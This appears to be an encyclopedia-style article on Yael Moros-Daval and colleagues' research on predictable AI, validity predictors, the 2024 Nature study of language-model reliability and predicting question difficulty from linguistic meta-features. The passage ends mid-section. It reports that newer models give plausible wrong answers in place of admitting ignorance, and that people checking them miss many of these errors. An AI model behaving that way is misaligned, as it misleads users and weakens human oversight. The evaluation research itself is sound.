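# Yael Moros-Daval: research on AI evaluation and predictability

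## Career, colleagues and the idea of predictable AI

Yael Moros-Daval is a doctoral student and researcher in artificial intelligence at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), a technical university in Spain. Moros-Daval works on AI evaluation, the testing of what AI systems can and cannot do, and in particular on whether people can predict where a system will succeed or fail. Moros-Daval is the first author of a 2024 conference paper on predicting, from a question's wording, how difficult it will be for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Moros-Daval also co-authored two studies in *Nature*, one in 2024 on the reliability of language models and one in 2026 on ADeLe, a method for predicting whether a model will succeed at a new task.

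Little of Moros-Daval's career is on public record. In *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features* (2024), Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge a grant for master's studies from the regional government and ValgrAI, the Valencian graduate school and research network for artificial intelligence. They do not say who held it, but Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo were already established academics. The most recent record, Universitat Politècnica de València's April 2026 news release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, lists Moros-Daval among the PhD students on the study's Valencian team. Public records of a first degree or any earlier thesis are not easy to find.

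The team is based at the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (VRAIN), part of UPV. Its most senior member in this line of work is José Hernández-Orallo. According to his web page, he is director of research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, research professor at the University of Cambridge, and professor on partial leave at UPV. Fernando Martínez-Plumed is a senior lecturer in computer science at UPV and a VRAIN researcher.

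*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general programme behind the work. Its author list gives affiliations, but no job titles, for three more collaborators: Lexin Zhou, the lead author (VRAIN and Cambridge's computer science department), Cèsar Ferri (VRAIN and ValgrAI) and Wout Schellaert (VRAIN). Moros-Daval is the tenth of its fifteen authors. The team first submitted the paper in October 2023, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in January 2026 after revision. In the contribution statement, all fifteen take credit for the writing and seven, not including Moros-Daval, for the conception. The ideas that follow therefore belong to the team, and Moros-Daval's documented contribution is to the writing.

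### Why an average score is not enough

Developers usually report an AI system's performance as an average over a benchmark, a fixed set of test items, called instances, used to score and compare systems. The average describes performance on the whole set, but a user has one instance at a time, and two systems with the same average may behave quite differently on it.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, adapting a figure from earlier work by Burnell and colleagues. Each car is expected to succeed on 62.5% of journeys, but the cars differ in how their failures are distributed across road windiness and fog, both of which a passenger can check before leaving. Car A's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and car B's on the fog. A passenger can predict the results of C and D with a simple rule that uses both features. For E and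 F no simple rule works, and there may be no pattern to find.

A passenger of car A can therefore check the map and take the train when the route includes the wrong kind of road. Car E has the same benchmark score, but its passenger faces odds of five in eight every morning and has no way to improve them.

Zhou and colleagues propose that AI systems should be "predictably valid", meaning that users know precisely and reliably where they work. They present this as a third aim, alongside proving a system correct for every input, as engineers try to do in some parts of computer science, and being right on average, which machine learning researchers have mostly settled for. They consider proof out of reach for general-purpose systems, which have no single specification to check against, and they think even a very high average is not enough. Their practical reasons include liability, which depends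 on whether someone could have foreseen the harm, and human control. For example, a driver who must take the wheel in difficult conditions needs to know about them early enough.

### A formal definition

The thing to predict is a validity indicator, a measurable outcome of using an AI system, such as correctness or safety. Predictability is the degree to which someone can anticipate such indicators. To make this exact, Zhou and colleagues consider a distribution of triples, each made up of an instance *i*, a system *s* and a user *u*. Validity *V* is a random variable, because the same system may do well on one occasion and badly on the next. The traditional goal of AI is to maximise the average of *V*. The new quantity is unpredictability:

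unpredictability = the minimum, over all predictors p̂ in a family F, of the expected value of S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v )

In the formula, a predictor p̂ receives the instance, the system and the user, and gives a probability for each possible outcome. The system then runs, and the actual outcome is *v*. The function S penalises the forecast according to how far it was from *v*. The predictor's loss is its average penalty over many triples of instance, system and user, and the unpredictability of the whole setup is the lowest loss of any predictor in the family.

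S has to be a strictly proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If every journey either succeeds or fails, a forecaster who knows only the average success rate and forecasts 62.5% before every journey gets a Brier score of about 0.234 for each of the six cars. A logistic function (an S-shaped curve that turns features into a probability) does much better on cars A and B with one feature as its input, but needs two features for C and D. Small models of this kind still predict poorly for E and F.

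Unpredictability is therefore always relative to a family of predictors and the data and computation available to them, so a system that looks erratic today may turn out to be predictable once someone finds the right feature. Some error, however, can't be removed by any predictor. If an outcome is random, with a 0.7 chance of success, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and its expected Brier score is still 0.21. This irreducible part is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information or weak models, and better predictors can reduce it.

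Burnell and colleagues had already made similar measurements on navigation tasks from the AnimalAI Olympics, a competition between AI agents. Forecasts based on the overall success rate of all agents had a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own average lowered the score to 0.176, and adding features of the individual task lowered it to 0.148. With just three features (the reward's size, distance and position on one axis), the score was 0.154. Most of the improvement came from using each agent's own average, while the task features added a smaller gain that averages could not provide.

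### The base system and the validity predictor

In this scheme, the base system solves the original problem, such as driving the car to its destination. A validity predictor, which Zhou and colleagues also call an assessor, has the separate task of estimating, before the base system runs, whether the result will be valid. Developers can train the predictor with ordinary machine learning, using records of past instances and whether their results were valid.

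The predictor only has to forecast whether the car will arrive safely, not everything the base system will do. Nobody can forecast every turn of the wheel, since that would mean forecasting the pedestrians and the other cars as well. Zhou and colleagues expect safe arrival to be easier to predict because it is a much coarser question, although a sudden manoeuvre by another driver can still make the forecast wrong. The same reasoning applies to creative work. Someone who asks for a marketing speech wants to be surprised by the wording but still wants to know in advance whether it will be offensive.

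A predictor may also use information that the base system never receives, such as ratings of how complex or noisy an instance is, or the results of other systems on similar instances. If stronger systems fail on those instances, the base system probably will too.

### What to predict, and how far ahead

Correctness and safety are the obvious indicators, but fairness, energy consumption, response time and game scores would serve equally well. The horizon, written *h*, is the time between the forecast and the outcome. An earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assigns a horizon to each of ten examples, among them these five:

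| Situation | Validity indicator | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reformats messy data | Accuracy of the output | Close to zero |
| A chatbot provider screens a single prompt | Safety of the output | Close to zero |
| A self-driving car sets out on a trip | Safe arrival | Above zero |
| A company plans its next large model | Accuracy on a range of tasks | Long |
| A person uses a chatbot over a long period | Dependence on the chatbot | Long |

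The formula above is enough for the short cases. For the long ones, Zhou and colleagues extend it so that the predictor uses the whole history of instances, systems, users, outputs and outcomes up to time *t* to forecast validity at time *t* + *h*. A car journey can be treated either as one event with one outcome or as a chain of events.

Forecasts also differ in how specific they are. Scaling laws, which relate a language model's average error to its size, training data and computation, allow developers to forecast the performance of a model that does not yet exist, but usually only in aggregate. Research on software and cybersecurity tasks provides an intermediate case, predicting an agent's success mainly from the time a human expert would need. The agent's chance of success falls along a logistic curve as the logarithm of that time rises. Unlike an aggregate forecast, this kind of prediction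 gives a user a reason to trust or distrust the system with a particular job.

### Explanations and self-reported confidence

Researchers in explainable AI try to establish what led a system to a decision, usually after the decision. A validity predictor works beforehand and doesn't need to explain the mechanism. If a delivery robot loses a parcel, an explanation may help the engineers, but a warning would have been more useful to the customer. The success of a simple, transparent system can also be hard to predict. A program that sends every customer complaint to the same department is easy to explain, but predicting which complaints it will route correctly requires working out where each one belongs, which was the original problem.

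An alternative that appears to take less work is to use the system's own confidence. On accuracy alone, this can work well. In a 2022 experiment on data reformatting, the confidence of four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, gave Brier scores between 0.096 and 0.122. A small external predictor did slightly worse for every version, with scores between 0.125 and 0.144.

The argument for a separate predictor therefore depends on other reasons. Zhou and colleagues point out that the model has to run before it gives a confidence estimate, so the user has already paid for the answer. Further training on human preferences can also damage calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate. A model's self-confidence generally concerns only its performance, whereas a developer can build separate predictors for safety, cost or any other measurable outcome. And a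 system that has to both perform and grade itself may sacrifice one goal for the other.

People are a third possible source of forecasts, but untrained users do not seem to be a good one. In experiments that Zhou and colleagues summarise, Dreyfuss and Raux found that participants judged an AI system as they would judge a person. They distrusted it after one mistake on a question that seemed easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, about the same as answering "50%" every time, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor.

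### Should predictability come before performance?

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues write that predictability "should be prioritised over performance". Later they make the milder claim that the more predictable of two systems is preferable if all else is equal. That is easy to accept. An obvious objection to the stronger claim is that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, because a predictor that always answers "failure" is never wrong about it.

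Zhou and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the example of a language model that routes complaints to five departments. A router that is always right and one that is always wrong both get a predictability of 1.00. Their figures for two further routers understate the problem. In their table, a router that sends everything to a department that should receive 15% of the complaints gets 0.70, and one that chooses at random gets 0.20. But predictability in this example means the chance that the best predictor correctly foresees success or failure. Always predicting failure would be right 85% of the time for the single-department router and 80% for the random one. By that definition, bad systems are highly predictable even when nobody knows which instances they get wrong.

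Zhou and colleagues respond by judging validity and predictability together. They define a validity envelope as the largest part of the range of use in which average validity is at least some level ω and the predictor's loss is at most some level σ. A system that always fails is predictable, but it has no envelope for any ω above zero. Car A has a large envelope, which its passengers can find on a map.

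In the GPT-3 experiment, the researchers applied such a rule by withholding every instance that the external predictor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers among the remaining instances rose from 55.2% to 69.2%. A stricter threshold would raise that share further but discard more correct answers.

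There is no formula for trading accuracy against predictability. Among the AnimalAI agents, Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru could come out as preferable when the two qualities are plotted. But neither agent is better on both, so whoever is going to use them has to decide which quality matters more. The stronger claim is most convincing where a failure would do serious harm and little is lost by declining to use the system. That is true of a car on a foggy mountain road, but probably not of a program that drafts wedding invitations, whose user can throw away a bad draft in seconds.

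## The 2024 Nature study of language model reliability

Most chatbot users have no validity predictor to consult. Their most natural expectation is that the system will get easy questions right and fail, if at all, on hard ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested that expectation on three families of language models from 2020 to 2023 in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Moros-Daval is the fourth of the paper's six authors, all members of the Valencian team. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* names Hernández-Orallo as the project lead.

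The title refers to two things developers do to improve a model. Scaling up means making it larger or training it on more data with more computation. Shaping up means adjusting the trained model with instructions, human feedback or output filters, so that it does what users ask.

Zhou and colleagues use addition to illustrate the problem. Early models failed at "20 + 183", so nobody used them for arithmetic. Later models can add 50-digit numbers, which tempts people to use them as calculators, but one of these models fails at "Add 3913 and 92" even though it answers "3913 + 92 =" correctly.

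### Models, questions and responses

The team tested 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific collaboration. Some were raw, meaning their developers had only trained them on text, and others were shaped up. Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models exist in both versions with the same initial training, so the team could separate the effect of shaping up from that of scaling up.

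Each model answered questions from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Instances | Task | Stand-in for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagram | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | 2,341 | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | 1,544 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human difficulty ratings |
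| Transforms | 730 | Rework information, such as a date or an agenda | Length of the text and amount of editing |

For each benchmark, the team collected 15 natural phrasings from sources such as textbooks and exams, and tested every model on every instance in all 15. This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to mark by hand, so the team wrote pattern-matching rules to sort them into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses are those that give no answer, including refusals, statements of ignorance and unrelated text.

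Comparing the difficulty of a sum with that of an anagram requires a common scale. In the first of two human studies, the team asked participants, mostly non-experts, how hard they expected questions to be. It then converted each measure of difficulty to a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people whom participants expected to fail. Turning "efe" into "fee" scores 18, "ngiotuq" (quoting) scores 50, and a 16-letter anagram scores 97. In the locality benchmark, even a question about the surroundings of Toronto scores 92, so "easy" there can mean only that a question is easier than others in the benchmark.

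In the second human study, participants judged whether each model output was correct, incorrect or avoidant, and could also say they were unsure.

### Three ways to measure reliability

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model succeeds on what people find easy and fails only on what they find hard. A model with perfect concordance gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it, so a graph of its success looks like a single downward step. A more gradual slope means a lower score. The score doesn't depend on where the step falls, so a model that can add only single digits, but never fails at that, has perfect concordance. A newer model can therefore score lower than an older one without getting worse at anything, if it succeeds on some of the hard instances and fails on others.

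Prompting stability is the chance that a response stays in the same category when the phrasing changes. The team calculates this separately for correct responses and for all others, averages the two results and rescales the average to run from 0 to 100. Suppose two models are both correct 80% of the time. The first gets 80% of the instances right in all 15 phrasings and the rest wrong in all 15, so its stability is 100. The second gets every instance right in 12 phrasings and wrong in three. Its stability is 0, because seeing it succeed with one phrasing doesn't help a user predict how it will do with another. The team also calculates both measures with correct and avoidant responses grouped together as "prudent".

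The remaining measure is the share of failures that are wrong answers. If *a* is the number of avoidant responses and *i* the number of incorrect ones, the share is *i*/(*a* + *i*). Zhou and colleagues call a high value ultracrepidarianism, an old word for giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Here is how it works for two invented models that each give 100 responses:

| Invented example | Older model | Newer model |
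|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 60 |
| Avoidant | 50 | 5 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 35 |
| Share of failures that are wrong answers | 29% | 88% |
| Share of answers given that are wrong | 40% | 37% |

The newer model is correct twice as often as the older one, but when it fails, it nearly always gives a wrong answer, while the older one usually gives none. The last row, which is not one of the study's measures, shows that when the models do answer, the newer one is still slightly less likely to be wrong.

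### Failures on easy questions

People's sense of difficulty was a useful guide to how well the models would do. Success fell as difficulty rose for all the models, and the correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition.

No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level in any benchmark, with science scores adjusted for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. In 2022, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that the mismatch between what humans and machines find difficult might shrink with time, but the team found no sign of that in these models.

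In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024), a Universitat Politècnica de València news release about the study, Moros-Daval said that models are less accurate on tasks that people find difficult but also make mistakes on simple ones, so "there is no 'safe zone' in which models can be trusted to work perfectly".

Answering perfectly is a demanding standard that many people would fail on a page of short sums. The LLaMA results also fall short of much weaker standards, but GPT-4 came close to having a safe zone in the science benchmark, where its answers were almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

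In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), a collection of reactions from outside experts, Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia called the paper "very well done" but objected that anagrams, additions and geographical questions are particularly hard for language models and that few people use them for these tasks. His objection weakens the evidence from those three benchmarks. It applies less to the transforms benchmark, which consists of office work such as extracting part of an email address or rescheduling a conference, because both GPT and LLaMA models failed on easy instances of that work.

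### Wrong answers in place of no answer

As developers scaled up and shaped up their models, the models avoided far fewer questions and often gave wrong answers instead. In the GPT family, this change occurred between GPT-3 ada, the smallest model, and text-davinci-003. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost vanished with GPT-4. The LLaMA family changed in the same direction, but less.

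The clearest evidence on the cause comes from comparing raw models with their shaped-up versions, which avoided answering much less often and gave many more wrong answers. BLOOM's developers shaped their models only by training them on a variety of tasks with instructions, without human feedback, so feedback from people who dislike evasive answers can't be the whole explanation. Scaling up also contributed, since larger raw models gave considerably more wrong answers, though they were also correct more often.

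Zhou and colleagues report that the raw models mostly avoided questions by producing text that nobody could interpret as an answer. When shaped-up models avoided a question, they were more likely to say that they didn't know, which the team counts as progress, although the pattern was inconsistent. Desmarais, in the Euronews article *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer*, instead reported that earlier models would say they could not find the answer or needed more information.

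So the old models were not being cautious. This objection narrows the team's concern but does not remove it, because failures still became harder to notice. A user can see at once that a page of irrelevant text is no answer, but has to check a plausible city name to find out that it is wrong.

A cautious system would also avoid hard questions more often than easy ones. The team found only a few weak correlations between difficulty and avoidance, including for the last three GPT models on anagrams, locality and science. In most cases, wrong answers increased with difficulty without a matching increase in avoidance. The models did not answer correctly or decline to answer consistently enough to make errors improbable in any range of difficulty.

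### Phrasing and human checking

The newer, shaped-up models were generally less sensitive to phrasing than the raw models, with GPT improving more than LLaMA. Raw models were highly sensitive to wording even on addition problems, which are hardly ambiguous, and some could solve easy instances only when the prompt was carefully phrased.

Some variation remained at every level of difficulty. Certain phrasings worked unusually well on hard instances but worse on easy ones. A user who finds that a phrasing works on a hard problem and then relies on it for routine questions may get more errors than before.

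In the second human study, people often failed to catch wrong answers when they checked them. Engadget reports that participants typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as correct. They did so even on questions they could recognise as hard, and although they could choose "unsure". Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which both the models and the people checking them made few errors. Both are simple to verify. For an anagram, anyone can compare the letters of the proposed word with those in the puzzle.

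The evidence supports a narrower claim than Hernández-Orallo's conclusion that "humans are not able to supervise these models", because the participants were mostly non-experts and some of the questions came from graduate chemistry. A chemist would presumably catch more of the models' mistakes on those questions. But many chatbot users lack expert knowledge, and the study was meant to represent them.

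### Whether "less reliable" is the right description

The title's claim depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. In the invented example above, if each model gets one point for a correct answer, nothing for avoidance and a penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer, the older model scores 30 − 20*k* and the newer one 60 − 35*k*. They tie when *k* is 2, meaning that a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good. The newer model scores higher below that value and the older one above it, but above it both scores are negative, so the user would do best to ask neither.

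A wrong drug name in a patient's records may well pass that threshold, but a wrong anagram almost never will. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy and prudence separately, so readers can apply their own penalty for wrong answers, although the paper's title already assumes one.

They do not claim that scaling up and shaping up must have these effects. They suggest that developers were pursuing high benchmark scores and answers that looked diligent, and that training had usually penalised hedging. They propose adding people's expectations of difficulty to the training objective and giving models built for medicine and other critical fields an option to decline to answer.

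The outside experts were mostly favourable. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called the study "rigorous", and Teodoro Calonge of the University of Valladolid said it confirmed what he already suspected. The main complaint was the age of the models. Kaltenbrunner regretted the absence of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering, which had come out only two weeks earlier. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid tried the paper's example questions on o1-preview and saw "a significant improvement" on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

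Universitat Politècnica de València stated that the same problems persisted in o1 and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The supporting examples are in an online document by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, who call them anecdotal. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" from nineteen jumbled letters but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". In others, o1 models spent more than 100 seconds on a very hard question and then answered it wrongly instead of giving up.

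These accounts are compatible because a new model can solve many old questions and still fail on others. Looking for failures or trying a few old questions doesn't measure how often the model fails, so the 2024 evidence leaves the question open for o1.

### What newer models show

Systematic figures now exist for much more recent models, at least on avoidance. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as incorrect answers divided by all responses that are not correct. This is the same ratio as *i*/(*a* + *i*), except that partly correct answers also count in the denominator.

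The rates vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Google's two recent models have much lower rates, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

All four are advanced models that follow instructions, but one gives a wrong answer in more than half of its failures and another in one failure out of 25. The shift from avoidance to error that Zhou and colleagues measured therefore looks like a result of how developers trained models up to 2023, not something that scaling up and shaping up always cause. This fits their suggestion that developers' aims were responsible. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training makes the difference, because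 the four models have no raw versions to compare, whereas LLaMA and BLOOM did.

The rate can also change quickly within one company. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. However, Carbon has a higher rate than Argon despite being more capable overall.

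Declining to answer can reduce the number of correct answers as well as wrong ones, and the benchmark's net score helps to estimate both. The score goes up for correct answers, down for wrong ones and is unaffected by refusals. Artificial Analysis gives 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5. If the score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, then Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, against about 65% and 17% for Opus 5.5. On these estimates, Opus 5.5 is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

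These figures do not show whether a safe zone exists. The hallucination rate covers all of a model's failures together, so a model with a low rate could still make its few errors on questions that everyone considers easy. The benchmark also does not repeat the 2024 study's tests of sums, anagrams or editing.

Moros-Daval has since taken up both problems, avoidance and easy questions, in a doctoral thesis. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025), a two-page, single-author conference paper, describes a two-step method. The first step estimates the model's confidence in its answer, either from its outputs alone or from its internal states and probabilities. The second sets a threshold, such as 80%, below which the model replies "I don't know". Earlier studies of such rules measured only overall accuracy. Moros-Daval also wants to know whether the model abstains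 on questions that people find trivial or on ones they find hard, and hopes to define a "safe operating area" in which users get either a correct answer or "I don't know".

Even with perfect calibration, one in five answers given at exactly 80% confidence will be wrong. A higher confidence threshold removes more of these errors but, as in the GPT-3 experiment, also removes some correct answers. If the model withholds answers to sums as simple as "3913 + 92", its users will do them on a calculator instead.

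## Predicting task difficulty from the language of a question

The *Nature* study's proxies for difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum, work only within their own benchmarks. In a paper at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) the same year, Moros-Daval (the corresponding author) and colleagues looked for properties that they could rate in any written question.

Moros-Daval and colleagues studied how much of a model's failure on a task comes from the language of the task, and how much from the reasoning or knowledge it requires. A model that gets a legal question wrong may have misread a double negative, lost track of the argument or never learned the relevant law, and its benchmark score is the same in each case. The researchers rated the language of thousands of questions and tested how well the ratings predicted which questions most models would get wrong.

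### The eleven meta-features

A meta-feature is a property of an instance, rated on a scale and used to predict difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, a question about a chess player's options when a knight is under attack is rated 2 for reasoning and 0.2 for vocabulary. A request for the exact definition of "sesquipedalian" is rated 0 for reasoning and 0.7 for vocabulary.

| Meta-feature | What the rating measures | Scale |
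|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Imperfect or unknown information | 0 to 10 |
| Negation | Denials, contradictions and negative statements | From 0 |
| Time | Expressions of time, duration or frequency | From 0 |
| Space | Expressions of position, area or size | From 0 |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are | 0 to 1 |
| Modality | Claims that something is necessary, possible or impossible | From 0 |
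| Theory of mind | Understanding people by attributing mental states to them | From 0 |
| Reasoning | Drawing conclusions from facts or premises | From 0 |
| Compositionality | Levels at which parts combine into the meaning of the whole | From 1 |
| Anaphora | Pronouns and other words that refer back to something | From 0 |
| Noise | Typing errors per character | From 0 |

Moros-Daval and colleagues chose these properties because earlier research had linked them to language comprehension. Psychologists have found, for instance, that negation makes a sentence harder to process. Some scales use a counting rule, while others use example sentences for each level. The team concedes that the more subjective levels are conventions with no true value to check them against. The team also included reasoning and theory of mind, which are not strictly linguistic, because they apply to any subject.

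### How the method works

To rate each instance, the team split it into sentences and answer choices and sent GPT-4 a separate prompt for each piece and each meta-feature. In each prompt, they told GPT-4 to act as a linguistics expert, defined the meta-feature, gave its scale and a few rated examples, and asked for the level of the new sentence. If GPT-4 gave a number outside the scale, they replaced it with the nearest permitted value.

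The rating for the whole instance is the average of the ratings for its pieces. If a question has four sentences and GPT-4 rates their negation at 2, 0, 0 and 0, the question gets 0.5. Averaging ignores length, so a puzzle twice as long with the same density of negatives also gets 0.5, although the solver has twice as many to keep track of. Rating sentences separately can also miss reasoning that depends on combining several of them.

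The team applied this procedure to about 25,000 instances and obtained more than 933,000 ratings, or between three and four rated pieces per instance. The instances came from 13 tasks in two public collections, BIG-bench and Stanford's HELM. Both already included many language models' answers to each question, so the team did not have to run the models again.

The difficulty of an instance is the share of models that got it wrong:

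difficulty = 1 − (number of models that answered correctly ÷ number of models tested)

If 24 of 32 models answer a question correctly, its difficulty is 0.25. This is difficulty for a group of models, whereas the *Nature* study measured difficulty for people. The number also doesn't show which eight models failed, so a forecast of 0.25 is less specific than a validity predictor's forecast for one particular system.

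The team predicted difficulty from the eleven ratings using a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are averaged. Each tree sorts instances by a series of thresholds, such as whether the vocabulary rating is above 0.6. The team trained a separate forest for each task on 75% of the instances and tested it on the remaining 25%.

It then trained forests on readability formulas and measures of word variety instead. Readability formulas use countable features to estimate how hard a text is for people to read. The Flesch score, for example, uses sentence length and syllables, while FORCAST, designed for technical documents, uses the number of one-syllable words. The type-token ratio, a measure of variety, divides the number of different words by the total, so "the cat chased the dog" scores 0.8. These measures are much cheaper than hundreds of thousands of GPT-4 ratings.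 The team calculated them on the question joined to its correct answer, but someone who wanted a forecast before asking the question would not have that answer.

### Reading the scores

The main measure of success is R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared distances from the average difficulty)

A perfect predictor has an R² of 1, and one that predicts the average difficulty for every question has an R² of 0. Suppose three test questions have difficulties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Predictions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give an R² of 0.89. Predictions of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which reverse the order, give −3. A negative value means the predictor did worse than predicting the average, usually because it learned patterns from the training questions that did not hold for the test questions.

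Moros-Daval and colleagues report these values for the 13 tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Meta-features | Readability and word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Reasoning | Decide whether one statement about beliefs follows from another | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| Formal Fallacies | Tell valid arguments from invalid ones | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Legal Support | Make fine distinctions in legal reasoning | 0.30 | 0.05 |
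| BBQ | Answer questions that test for social bias | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions truthfully | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| MMLU College Chemistry | Answer exam questions | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| MMLU Computer Security | Answer exam questions | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| MMLU US Foreign Policy | Answer exam questions | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MMLU Econometrics | Answer exam questions | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Abstract Narrative Understanding | Match a story to a proverb | 0.06 | −0.01 |
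| HellaSwag | Use common sense about everyday situations | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| OpenbookQA | Use common sense and basic science | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| LSAT | Solve law school admission problems | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The meta-features had their clearest success on Epistemic Reasoning, where they explained 90% of the variation in difficulty and the readability measures explained none. One question in this task states that Charles remembers that Amelia believes something, and asks whether it follows that Amelia believes it. It does, because "remembers" implies that the thing remembered is true. It would not follow if Charles only suspected it. A formula that counts syllables would give the two versions nearly the same score, but a rating of uncertainty can distinguish them, which may explain why the meta-features did better. The team suggests only that the meta-features may capture relevant characteristics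 that traditional measures miss.

On the four subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the ratings gave no clear advantage. Readability did slightly better on three subjects and slightly worse on chemistry, but differences of 0.02 or 0.03 on a single split of the data are too small to rank the methods. Someone who wanted only a forecast for these subjects could have used readability instead of paying for GPT-4.

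Neither approach worked on the last four tasks in the table. For at least two of them, HellaSwag and OpenbookQA, the difficulty scores came from only six models, so they could take only seven values. If each model independently has an even chance of answering a question correctly, the question's measured difficulty will typically be off by about 0.2 through luck alone with six models, compared with about 0.09 with 32. Even an excellent predictor would look poor against such noisy scores. Moros-Daval and colleagues mention the small number of models but also suggest that these tasks need more advanced abilities than the ratings cover, and their results can't separate the two explanations.

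The paper also overstates one result. It lists HellaSwag among the tasks that benefit from meta-features, because the average size of the error was smaller with them than with readability, and it credits the meta-features with "depth in capturing commonsense knowledge". But the R² was 0.02, so the predictions were hardly better than using the task's average difficulty for every question.

### Does good prediction mean that the difficulty is linguistic?

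Moros-Daval and colleagues conclude that a task has "a linguistic base" when both sets of measures predict well. One reason to doubt this is that the eleven meta-features include reasoning and theory of mind, so a forest that uses them all could predict well by detecting non-linguistic demands.

The ranking of the meta-features partly answers this objection. Vocabulary was the most important to the random forests, with an average rank of 1.46 out of eleven across the tasks, followed by uncertainty at 2.38 and noise at 5.77. Even in the eight tasks where meta-features had the lower error, reasoning had an average rank of 6.38. However, the usual importance measure for random forests favours properties with many distinct values, so part of the ranking may reflect the scales. Vocabulary is a decimal and uncertainty runs from 0 to 10, while a count of negatives in a sentence is usually 0 or 1.

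The importance of vocabulary also helps to explain the close results on MMLU, because unusual words affect readability measures too. But rare words often accompany specialised knowledge. One computer security question asks what exploiting the Heartbleed bug permits (the answer is reading outside the bounds of a buffer). Moros-Daval and colleagues treat such questions mainly as tests of vocabulary and comprehension, since they require conceptual understanding but no complex reasoning. Yet simpler wording would not help a model that has never learned about Heartbleed. The rare word may predict failure here because it marks a topic that few models have learned well, in which case the difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge.

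The ratings also needed more checking. The paper states that automated ratings are typically as accurate as human ones, but it supports this with a 2012 textbook on annotation, published long before GPT-4. The paper reports no comparison between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings on these eleven scales. The forests' success shows that the ratings contain useful information, but not that a rating of 3 for uncertainty means what a linguist would mean by it.

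The team also did not test a forest on a task it had not been trained on. Someone with a new kind of question would first have to collect many models' answers to many similar questions, and by then would know a good deal about its difficulty. The method is more immediately useful to benchmark designers, who can use it to check whether their hard questions differ from the easy ones mainly in vocabulary.

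The scores also depend on when the models were built. The models ranged from 2 million to 540 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and even the largest dated from the early 2020s. If every current model answers a question correctly, the question's difficulty is now zero, and a task made up entirely of such questions has no variation in difficulty to predict.

### Later work on question difficulty

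Rewriting questions separates the possible causes more directly. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, after asking a language model to propose the causes. They object that features designed by experts are hard to extend to new domains. This criticism also applies to the eleven meta-features, although GPT-4 already did the rating.

Cui and colleagues estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

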